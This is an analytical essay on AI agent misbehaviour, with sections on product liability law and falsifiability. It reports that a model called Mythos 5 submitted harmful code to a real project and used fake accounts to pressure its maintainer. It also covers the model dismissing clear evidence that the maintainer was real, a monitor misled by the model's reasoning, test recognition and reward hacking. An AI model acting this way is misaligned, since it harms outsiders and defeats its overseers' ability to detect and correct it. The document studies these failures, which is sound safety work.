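The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

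The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. But the test had other faults. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods, and that it hadn't realised it needed to tell them not to manipulate people. Either fault may have contributed. However, if any imperfection in a test is enough to classify a model's behaviour as operational, no case can disprove the claim, because no test is perfect.

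The model might also not have known that it was dealing with a real person. In August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This explanation is also easy to stretch, because however many clues the model had, someone can say they weren't clear enough.

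### Sixteen clarifications

The institute's researchers tested that explanation by making the clues clearer in steps. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for the record of its work, so a program replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" used to mean people, and then made as many as 16 further edits. Together, these edits stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, that the model was on the live internet, and that the attack was out of scope and would affect real people.

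The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses, so nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section ordering the model not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25.

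This result greatly weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked information about the maintainer. The model had the information and could state the implications when asked, but its behaviour didn't change. It is also unlikely to have realised that it was in a replay, since it considered whether the responses were simulated in only 9% of runs.

The missing instruction remains a plausible part of the explanation, because a direct prohibition prevented most of the attacks. The unsolvable task does too, because every replay kept it and so they didn't test its effect. The replays also began with the attack already under way, so they can't show whether the same 16 clarifications would have stopped the model from starting one. Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect within three turns, which suggests that the clarifications might have worked better earlier. Researchers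 could test these possibilities by putting the clarifications into the original instructions, and by giving the model the same task with a legitimate solution.

Mythos 5's arguments resembled the defences of an unfalsifiable claim. In some answers, it reasoned that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real person, so the maintainer must be simulated. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. In a few answers, it treated independent sources agreeing on the date as a sign of a very good simulation. Disagreement would have been better evidence of a fake, so the model could have reached the same conclusion whether or not the sources agreed. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and they think training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task.

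### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

The institute tested whether other models would do the same by running eight of them through 100 simulated hacking exercises, most of them several times. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
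|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **Opus 5.5** | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model held back by obstacles may attack once it is skilled enough to get past them. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, which looks like a successful fix, but the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

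Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be its attack rates when it does and doesn't. Its overall attack rate is:

*r* = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

If Mythos 5 never attacks when it recognises a test, it must attack in about 61% of the other runs to reach 60% overall. A later model that attacked at the same rate when it didn't recognise the test, but recognised it 98% of the time, would attack in only about 1% of runs, much like Opus 5. Its behaviour outside tests might still be no better than that of Mythos 5.

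A different suspicion can raise the figures instead. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody is real may attack more readily than it would if it believed the people were real, so 32% could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 had also dismissed a real person as simulated.

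To find out whether later models behave better or only recognise tests more often, researchers would have to vary how likely a model is to suspect a test, much as Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed about their graders. They could tell Mythos 5 that it may be in an alignment test. If it still attacked in about 60% of runs, recognition alone couldn't explain why later models attack less. They could also rebuild the exercises from records of real work until the later models suspected a test as rarely as Mythos 5 did. If those models still almost never attacked, that would show their behaviour had improved.

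Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is difficult because the model may not mention it in its reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its reasoning. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times the institute's 0.3%, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and because its automated tester tried to provoke harmful actions. A developer who says a fix has brought the rate below 1% therefore has to specify the exercise and the actions counted.

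### What a repair leaves behind

Engineers can fix a hacking test by cutting off its internet access, since the test can run offline, but that won't work for an agent that has to read its user's mail and book travel. If the model is still disposed to break into real systems, an ordinary task that turns out to be impossible may be the next trigger. Fixing the test therefore doesn't show that the whole risk was operational for agents that work online.

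The disposition can also weaken other fixes. A monitor that reviews records after the model has acted flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which block escapes as they happen, would have caught the behaviour reliably.

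None of this shows that the disposition is inherent in AI. Anthropic had prepared some training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but it left them out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. Researchers later gave more exercises of this kind to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. The copy's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Both versions came from the same starting point, so this is better evidence that training can weaken the disposition than a comparison between different generations of models. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.

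The eight models in the institute's exercises came from only two companies, and similar training methods could have given several of them the same fault. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which would happen about one time in twenty if its true rate were 1%. A critic who thinks every capable agent has this disposition can fairly object that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. Researchers could check this objection if they had evidence, other than good behaviour, that the model had recognised the test.

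## Product law: when a safer version is a different product

Anthropic judged for itself how much its models were to blame for the break-ins. When a product injures someone and the two sides can't agree, a court may have to decide whether the danger was inherent in the product or a defect in its design. The answer can be worth millions of dollars, so each side has a reason to define the product in its own favour. American courts have therefore had to find a meaning of "inherent" that doesn't depend on either side's wording.

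### The safer design that the maker left out

Many courts start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must show that the alternative was feasible and practical when the maker sold the product. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the alternative need not have been on the market, as long as experts testify that a maker could reasonably have adopted it.

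This asks much more than the invented developer did, who called leaks operational because some conceivable change would remove them. The claimant has to name a design *d* and prove several things about it:

feasible(*d*) ∧ safer(*d*) ∧ (*d* still does the product's job)

A repair that nobody knows how to make fails the first condition, and never making the product fails the last. A car offered as a safer motorcycle also fails the last condition. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts gives this example in *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co* (2013), explaining that adding two wheels would destroy what riders want a motorcycle for.

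Under an older rule, from 1965, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect. Its drafters wrote that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful, though tobacco with something like marijuana in it might be. A danger that everyone knew about therefore couldn't be a defect, even if the maker could easily have removed it. Most states now weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and treat consumers' expectations as one factor among many.

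A maker can also be liable for an inherent danger. FindLaw describes a possible exception for products so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use them. A court may then hold the maker responsible even though no safer design exists.

### Knives and lawnmowers

Under a 1987 New Jersey statute, a maker is not liable for a product's design if the harm came from an "inherent" characteristic that ordinary users would recognise (New Jersey Legislature, *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2020). The defence does not cover workplace equipment, or dangers that "can feasibly be eliminated without impairing the usefulness of the product". Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026) lists the defence and its exceptions as current law.

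In *Roberts v. Rich Foods, Inc.* (1995), Justice Garibaldi explained for the state's Supreme Court that a product's danger is inherent when it comes from something "indispensable to its intended use". A carving knife needs an exposed, sharp blade. A lawnmower also needs a sharp blade, but not an exposed one, because the mower still cuts grass with a cover that reaches the ground. We earlier called this meaning of "inherent" inseparable.

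The maker can't win under this test by choosing a name for its product. Suppose a company sells an "open-blade mower" and correctly points out that a mower with a covered blade isn't one. The court would still ask whether the machine needs an exposed blade to cut grass.

In August 1987, a truck hit Anita Roberts's car and left her paraplegic. The driver told the police he had been driving at least 60 mph in a 45 mph zone while entering data in the X-300, an on-board computer that recorded mileage in each state for tax purposes. Its maker, Cadec, admitted it could have designed the computer to work only when the truck was stationary. A lower appeal court thought this admission settled the matter. The Supreme Court disagreed, because showing that a change is feasible does not show that the product would still be as useful.

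Cadec argued that entering data on the move was part of what the X-300 was for, which would make the distraction inherent. The court left this to a new jury but suggested looking at the computer's functions separately. Drivers pressed one button at a state line to record the mileage, and perhaps that had to work while the truck was moving. They then had to make further entries, which took about ten seconds, and Cadec's own guide told them to do this when it was safe. A jury could find that recording the mileage on the road was essential and that making the further entries there was merely convenient. Garibaldi wrote that a feature that is desirable but not necessary is not an inherent characteristic.

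### Is a light cigarette a safer cigarette?

Norma Rose smoked more than a pack of regular cigarettes a day for over 40 years. She quit in 1993, and two years later doctors found that she had lung cancer. She and her husband argued that two tobacco companies should have used less tar and nicotine, and a jury agreed. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and in 2008 New York's highest court upheld that decision six to one.

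Writing for the majority in *Adamo v Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, Judge Smith (2008) accepted that a jury could find light cigarettes safer than regular ones. But the claimants also had to show that a light cigarette "remains functional", and he held that a cigarette's only function is to give smokers pleasure. They therefore had to prove that smokers find light cigarettes as satisfying as regular ones. They hadn't tried to, and large numbers of smokers still preferred regular cigarettes when both kinds were on sale, which suggested that light ones were less satisfying.

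Smith didn't require this proof for every product. A circular saw cuts wood whether or not its owner enjoys using it, so a claimant can show that a safer saw works without asking about enjoyment. He compared cigarettes to the quick-drying lacquer sealer from an earlier case. A less flammable sealer existed, but the claimant lost because it took hours longer to dry. Smith also worried that a verdict for the smokers would make every sale of regular cigarettes grounds for a lawsuit. That would amount to banning a lawful product, which he thought only legislatures should do.

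Judge Pigott dissented. He thought the claimants had shown that a safer, working cigarette was possible, and that the majority was wrong to make them prove what consumers would accept. The companies had offered evidence that light cigarettes were not commercially viable, but the trial judge had excluded it as irrelevant. Pigott wanted a new trial where the companies could present it. This seems fairer than the majority's solution, because the claimants lost for failing to prove something the trial judge had ruled irrelevant.

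The majority's position can be tested, so it isn't true by definition. Researchers could let smokers try unlabeled light and regular cigarettes and ask which they prefer, without knowing the cancer risk of either. A light cigarette that smokers liked as much would meet the majority's standard. But the majority didn't discuss nicotine addiction, and part of a smoker's pleasure is relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes caused. If a cigarette's function is to satisfy that craving, a less addictive cigarette will do the job worse because it is less addictive.

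### "Not truly a cigarette"

In Massachusetts, Marie Evans began smoking Newport cigarettes at 13, after people gave out free ones at a playground near her home. She tried to quit more than fifty times and died of lung cancer at 54. Her son sued the maker, Lorillard. His experts proposed a cigarette without menthol, with much less tar and too little nicotine to cause addiction. They estimated that nicotine became addictive at about 0.4 to 0.5 milligrams per cigarette, and named three brands that had contained less than 0.05 milligrams in the 1980s. Lorillard itself had estimated in 1977 that, for a cigarette with very little tar and 0.35 milligrams of nicotine, the savings on tobacco would exceed the added manufacturing costs.

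Lorillard answered that the proposed design was "not truly a cigarette", in the court's summary, and that the dangers were inherent in all "ordinary cigarettes". Lorillard defined an ordinary cigarette as one with cancer-causing levels of tar and addictive levels of nicotine. Under that definition, its claim was that all cigarettes with dangerous levels of tar and nicotine have dangerous levels of tar and nicotine, which is the same tautology as "every agent that leaks, leaks".

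The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts rejected the definition. It agreed with Lorillard that the alternative to a cigarette must also be a cigarette, and that a jury can't condemn all cigarettes. But companies had long sold low-tar, low-nicotine brands as cigarettes, so a jury could find that the proposed design was one too. Anyone could check what had been sold as a cigarette without first measuring how dangerous it was.

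Lorillard had a better argument about function, similar to the one that had won in New York. The son's own experts conceded that addicted smokers wouldn't accept the safer cigarette. The court replied that this reasoning would protect addictive chemicals from every claim of defective design, especially the most addictive ones. It therefore judged the safer cigarette from the viewpoint of a "rational, informed consumer" whose freedom of choice addiction had not substantially impaired. Experts had testified that people start smoking for social reasons, not nicotine, so a jury could find that the safer cigarette would suit someone who wasn't yet addicted. The court upheld $35 million in compensation and ordered a new trial on punitive damages.

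The two courts and New Jersey's differ in how much usefulness a safer version may lose:

| | What the safer version must keep |
|---|---|
| **New Jersey** | The product's essential characteristics, so that the change doesn't significantly diminish its intended use |
| **New York**, where pleasing consumers is the only function | As much satisfaction as the original gives |
| **Massachusetts** | Enough performance that the loss is not "undue"; for cigarettes, in the eyes of someone who isn't addicted |

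Massachusetts juries have continued to accept alternative cigarette designs. In April 2026 the same court upheld a verdict against Philip Morris over the death of Barbara Fontaine, who had smoked for at least forty years. *Fontaine vs. Philip Morris USA Inc* (Wolohojian, 2026) reports that the jury found the company could have sold cigarettes with very little nicotine, cigarettes whose smoke people can't inhale, or products that heat tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris had told the jury that cigarettes are inherently dangerous but legal, and that none of the proposed designs was viable. The company appealed mainly over the punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from $1 billion to about $56 million, so the court did not have to decide whether a product that never burns tobacco is still a cigarette.

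### Who decides what a product is for?

The test of function stops a maker from winning by redefining the product, but the maker can try to redefine the function instead. In a motorcycle case that Garibaldi discusses, a rider with injured legs argued that Yamaha should have fitted crash bars. The trial judge objected that he was treating a motorcycle as simply a means of transport, a job that a car does more safely. The judge instead described it as an open-air, light and easily manoeuvrable vehicle, which made leg injuries look inherent, and ruled for Yamaha without a trial. An appeal court reversed the ruling because there was still a factual dispute over whether crash bars would have removed the danger without making the motorcycle less useful.

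So almost any danger can count as removable or inherent, depending on how broadly the function is described. "Recording mileage for taxes" doesn't require a driver to type on the motorway, but the narrower "recording mileage for taxes while driving" might. Neither description is dishonest, and a court has to choose one before it can compare designs.

Defining a product's purpose as "what consumers want" is especially risky, because consumers may want the thing that harms them. The Massachusetts court avoided this problem by choosing whose preferences to count, but that choice is also open to dispute. Addicted smokers buy a great many cigarettes, and the court set their preferences aside to give companies a reason to make safer ones, which is a sensible policy but doesn't establish what cigarettes are for.

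Evidence from outside the lawsuit can limit how far either side can stretch its definition of the product's function. For example, Cadec's guide tells drivers to wait until it is safe to enter data, so the company would struggle to persuade a jury that they need to do it while driving.

### Chatbots: what courts have decided so far

Lawsuits over chatbots have raised these questions, but the rulings so far mostly concern earlier steps. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. She alleged that her son Sewell became addicted to the app at 14 and that it caused his death by suicide in February 2024. The company argued that product law didn't apply because the app was a service.

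On May 21, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead. At that stage a court takes the claimant's allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened. The court held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and chatbots programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering.

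Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The court therefore never decided whether a safer version would have been the same product. An age check is like the cover on a lawnmower because adults could still use the app as before. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. The company could have argued that people use the app to talk to a convincing character, and that a character who sounds like a machine isn't convincing. Garcia could have replied that a chatbot can be entertaining without insisting, as she alleged many did, that it is a real person.

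In California, a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", meaning it pleases and agrees with users even when this harms them. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court accepts that description, it may never consider under product law whether a safer design was possible.

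Other rulings and motions have left the question open. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit against OpenAI. The judge was deciding whether the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defence would apply even if a safer design were easy to make.

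In a social media case that has gone further, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features caused harm "regardless of any of the content". Courts can apparently separate a platform's design from its content, though Meta expects to win on appeal and chatbots may be different.

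On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT's agreeable, engaging design encourages users to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has established these allegations. OpenAI told reporters that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

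The states rely on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the suits as alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. To prove that a company misled its customers, a state has to show that what the company told them was misleading, which may not require pointing to a safer design. But the states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and a judge considering such an order may have to ask which changes would leave it useful.

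The answer would depend on how the judge described ChatGPT's function. If its function is to give people answers they like, and users prefer flattery, a less flattering version does the job worse, and New York's reasoning about cigarettes would favour OpenAI. If its function is to give people accurate information and useful help, flattery isn't essential and may get in the way. Claimants who allege addiction might ask a court to consider only users who aren't dependent on the chatbot, as the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts did with smokers. They would have to argue for extending that approach, because the Massachusetts court called cigarettes uniquely addictive among lawful products and doubted its ruling would matter much for other products.

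## Rules that keep a claim of inherent risk open to refutation

A judge can make both sides say what a product is for before anyone compares designs. People who argue about AI risk in essays and interviews have no judge, so they need rules they can apply to themselves. Philosophers of science and mathematics have proposed several, and we can try them on the claim that AI agents inherently cheat on tasks.

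Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent cheats by passing the check on its work without doing the work, for example by editing the tests its program was supposed to pass. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that modern agents often do this, sometimes after people have told them not to. Saying that the cheating is inherent is a much stronger claim than saying that it happens often.

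### Popper: a rescue has to risk something

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, accepted that people can protect any theory from any result by blaming the instruments, doubting the experimenter's honesty or changing a definition. One philosopher of his day treated the melting point of lead as part of what "lead" means, so a metal that melted at another temperature would not be lead. Popper answered that chemists can identify lead by its atomic number, 82, and then the statement about its melting point could be false. He didn't think logic could stop anyone from choosing the other definition, so scientists have to decide not to save their theories that way.

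He allowed some rescues, however. As Patrick Maher explains in *Lecture 3 Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, a theory T usually yields a prediction E only with the help of some further assumption A:

(T ∧ A) → E

If a theory and an assumption together imply a prediction that turns out to be false, at least one of them must be false, but logic alone can't tell us which. Suppose the theory is that every agent cheats in at least 5% of runs, and the assumption is that agents behave in tests as they do at work. An agent then cheats in only 0.8% of test runs, and a defender of the theory rejects the assumption, saying that the agent recognised the test. Popper's rule allows this only if the new explanation leads to new testable predictions, so that the theory is no harder to refute than before. The defender could predict that the same agent will cheat in at least 5% of runs when the test looks like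 ordinary work. But if the defender's only evidence that the agent recognised the test is its good behaviour, the explanation breaks the rule.

The critic could then blame the new assumption, and then the next. *Falsification and refutation* describes how Popper tried to end this regress with "basic statements", simple reports of what happened. For agents, both sides could agree beforehand to accept the log of commands the agent ran.

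### Lakatos: find the hidden condition

The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing solids with flat faces, called polyhedra. Let V, E and F be the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class conjectures that every polyhedron gives the same answer:

V − E + F = 2

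The teacher offers a proof, but the pupils find shapes that don't fit. A pupil called Delta answers each one by adding to the definition of a polyhedron:

| Shape | V − E + F | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two triangular pyramids that share one edge | 3 | Exactly two faces must meet at each edge |
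| A star-shaped solid | −6 | Its faces aren't polygons, because their edges cross |
| A picture frame | 0 | Through any point, some plane must cut a true polyhedron in a single piece |

Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. Another pupil asks why Delta doesn't define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the matter for ever. Lakatos says that the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Baltzer seriously proposed more or less this definition.

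The teacher accepts the picture frame as a counterexample and looks for the step in the proof that fails. In the first step, the polyhedron is imagined as thin rubber, and once one face is cut out, the rest should stretch flat. A picture frame won't do this, so the proof relied on an unstated condition. The teacher adds that condition to the conjecture, which now covers only "simple" polyhedra, meaning those that do stretch flat. Anyone can check whether a shape is simple without calculating V − E + F.

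In the second part of the dialogue, Lakatos has a pupil refute the new conjecture too. A cube with a smaller cube on top is simple, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3 instead of 2. The proof had assumed that a line between two corners of a face always divides the face in two, which fails for the ring-shaped face around the small cube. The teacher adds a condition about such faces. Delta could have excluded this shape by definition too, but then nobody would have learned why it was an exception.

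Gregory Currie puts the repair in symbols. The conjecture ∀x (Px → Qx) becomes ∀x (P′x → Qx), where P′ contains the conditions that the proof needs. The critic's redefinition of "agent" in our opening example has the same form, but it includes leaking (Q) in the definition, whereas P′ doesn't mention Q. The teacher also makes his changes openly. When a pupil finds an error in one step of the proof, the teacher says that honesty prevents him from making "surreptitious changes" with sentences that begin "I meant".

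Another pupil, Beta, prefers to list exceptions. He excludes shapes with hollows, then shapes with tunnels, and finally limits the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher objects that any such list may be incomplete, and that the final limit may exclude many shapes for which the formula holds.

Someone who thinks agents cheat and then finds one that doesn't can respond in any of these three ways. A monster-barrer says it isn't a real agent. Someone who lists exceptions might restrict the claim to agents from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The restricted claim is testable, but it doesn't explain why those two companies should differ from the rest, and an honest agent from a third company will require another exception.

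To find a hidden condition, we have to ask why anyone expected agents to cheat. The testing company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reasons that if training rewards a model whenever its work gets through a check, the model may learn to satisfy the check and skip the work. This assumes that some training checks had loopholes. So the repaired claim is that agents cheat if their training included many tasks with such loopholes. An engineer can look for these loopholes without knowing how often the finished agent cheats.

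Lakatos later asked for more than this, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. As *Science as Successful Prediction* explains, a new theory is acceptable only if it says more than the one it replaces and leads to the discovery of new facts. The claim about loopholes could meet this standard. It predicts that if developers train two copies of a model on the same tasks and close the loopholes for only one, the other will cheat more.

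Popper's rule allows Lakatos's repair, even though a claim about fewer shapes is harder to refute. The rule is for people who want to keep their original theory, and the teacher has given his up. The demand for new predictions prevents people from repeatedly narrowing a claim until it covers nothing of interest.

### Chalmers: ban the disputed word

Sometimes the two sides agree about the facts and don't notice. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers retells a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they see that the answer depends on what "goes round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back.

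Chalmers proposes a test for such cases. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If there is one, they should argue about that; otherwise, their dispute was probably only about the word.

Suppose a critic and a developer disagree about whether a system is a real agent. If we ban the word "agent", we can still ask both how often the system will edit a test that its program can't pass. If they give the same answer to this and every similar question, they disagree only about a word. Otherwise, they can run an experiment to test their conflicting predictions.

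For disputes about what something is, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with numbered versions, and "cheating" needs the same treatment. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model cheats₁ if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's measure, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes it, is closer to cheating₂, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without genuinely completing the task. An agent that finds the answer in a file no rule told it to avoid has cheated₂ but may not have cheated₁. Researchers often include such cases. NIST, the American standards agency, has a category for agents that solve a task using information they weren't meant to have, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents will infer answers from data stored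 near the task.

It is safer to define cheating by actions that appear in the log, because a definition that depends on how the model describes its own actions would be hard to apply. MIRI quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of episodes the model gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models that had broken the rules of the institute's tests called this wrong less than half the time when asked.

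Chalmers calls his method a heuristic. It can fail when a language has no other words for the subject, and he thinks some disputes about words matter. A statute on AI agents would need a settled meaning for "agent", just as New York's inspection law needed one for "fish".

### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below is our own synthesis. It borrows from all three philosophers, but none of them proposes it.

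1. Describe the system class by what its members do, and name some existing systems that belong to it and some that don't.
2. Say whether "inherent" means universal, inseparable or by default.
3. State the risk as a rate. Say what counts as an occurrence, on which tasks, and who does the counting.
4. Say how much usefulness, money and time a fix may cost.
5. Name a result that would refute the claim.
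6. When someone presents a fixed system, have judges who don't know whether the risk is gone decide whether the system still belongs to the class.
7. If the boundary has to move, withdraw the old claim publicly and publish a new one.
8. Call the risk operational only when a working fix exists within the limits from step 4. Until then, call it unresolved.

Completing the first five steps before any testing settles the timing question from the two-question test, and using the judges settles the independence question.

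Suppose a critic claims that cheating is inseparable from the work of coding agents. The critic defines coding agents as systems that take a written request and then write, run and correct programs until they deliver a result, without a person approving each step. This definition includes Claude Code and Codex but excludes chess engines and chatbots without tools. The critic then predicts that no coding agent can complete at least 70% of a named set of tasks while cheating in fewer than 0.1% of runs. A fix for cheating may at most double the cost and length of a run. A single agent that meets both thresholds within these limits would refute the claim.

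This claim is much more open to refutation than "AI agents inherently cheat", because a developer would know exactly what to build to disprove it.

### What Gray Swan's figures refute

In early December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models, each tested in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. It also reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls its findings.

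Whether these figures refute the claim that agents inherently cheat depends on which version of it someone holds:

| Version of the claim | After Gray Swan's results |
|---|---|
| Every agent cheats in at least half of its runs | Refuted |
| Every agent cheats in at least 1% of its runs | In doubt, depending on the number of runs |
| Every agent cheats at least occasionally | Survives, but no finite test could refute it |
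| No agent can do its job without cheating | Open, because a cheating rate doesn't show how much work the agent completed |
| Agents cheat unless someone prevents it | Survives |

A rate of 0.8% is below 1%, but chance could explain the difference. If Gray Swan had run the model 250 times, 0.8% would mean two cases of cheating, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 3%. With 80 cases in 10,000 runs, the plausible range would shrink to between 0.6% and 1.0%, and the result would be strong evidence against the claim.

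All five leading models in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 report cheated at least sometimes, which also fits the claim that every agent cheats occasionally. But nobody can test this version of the claim without a rate, so step 3 requires one.

To test whether agents can do their jobs without cheating, we would need to know how many tasks each model completed honestly. As with hallucination rates, an agent could get a cheating rate of zero by giving up on every task. The low rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models make the claim less plausible, but they don't meet the conditions of a test.

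The claim that agents cheat by default is not refuted, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models not to cheat. "Default" can also mean two things here. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in "by default". He means the model as its developer released it, with whatever precautions the developer took. A critic who says that agents cheat by default means agents without any precautions, so both could be right about the same model.

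The critic also has to keep to the risk stated at the outset. Gray Swan also tests resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those figures matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't support a claim about cheating.

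### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that a developer presents an agent that doesn't cheat in any of *n* test runs. If its true cheating rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of such a record is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we look for the *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

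*p* ≈ 3/*n*

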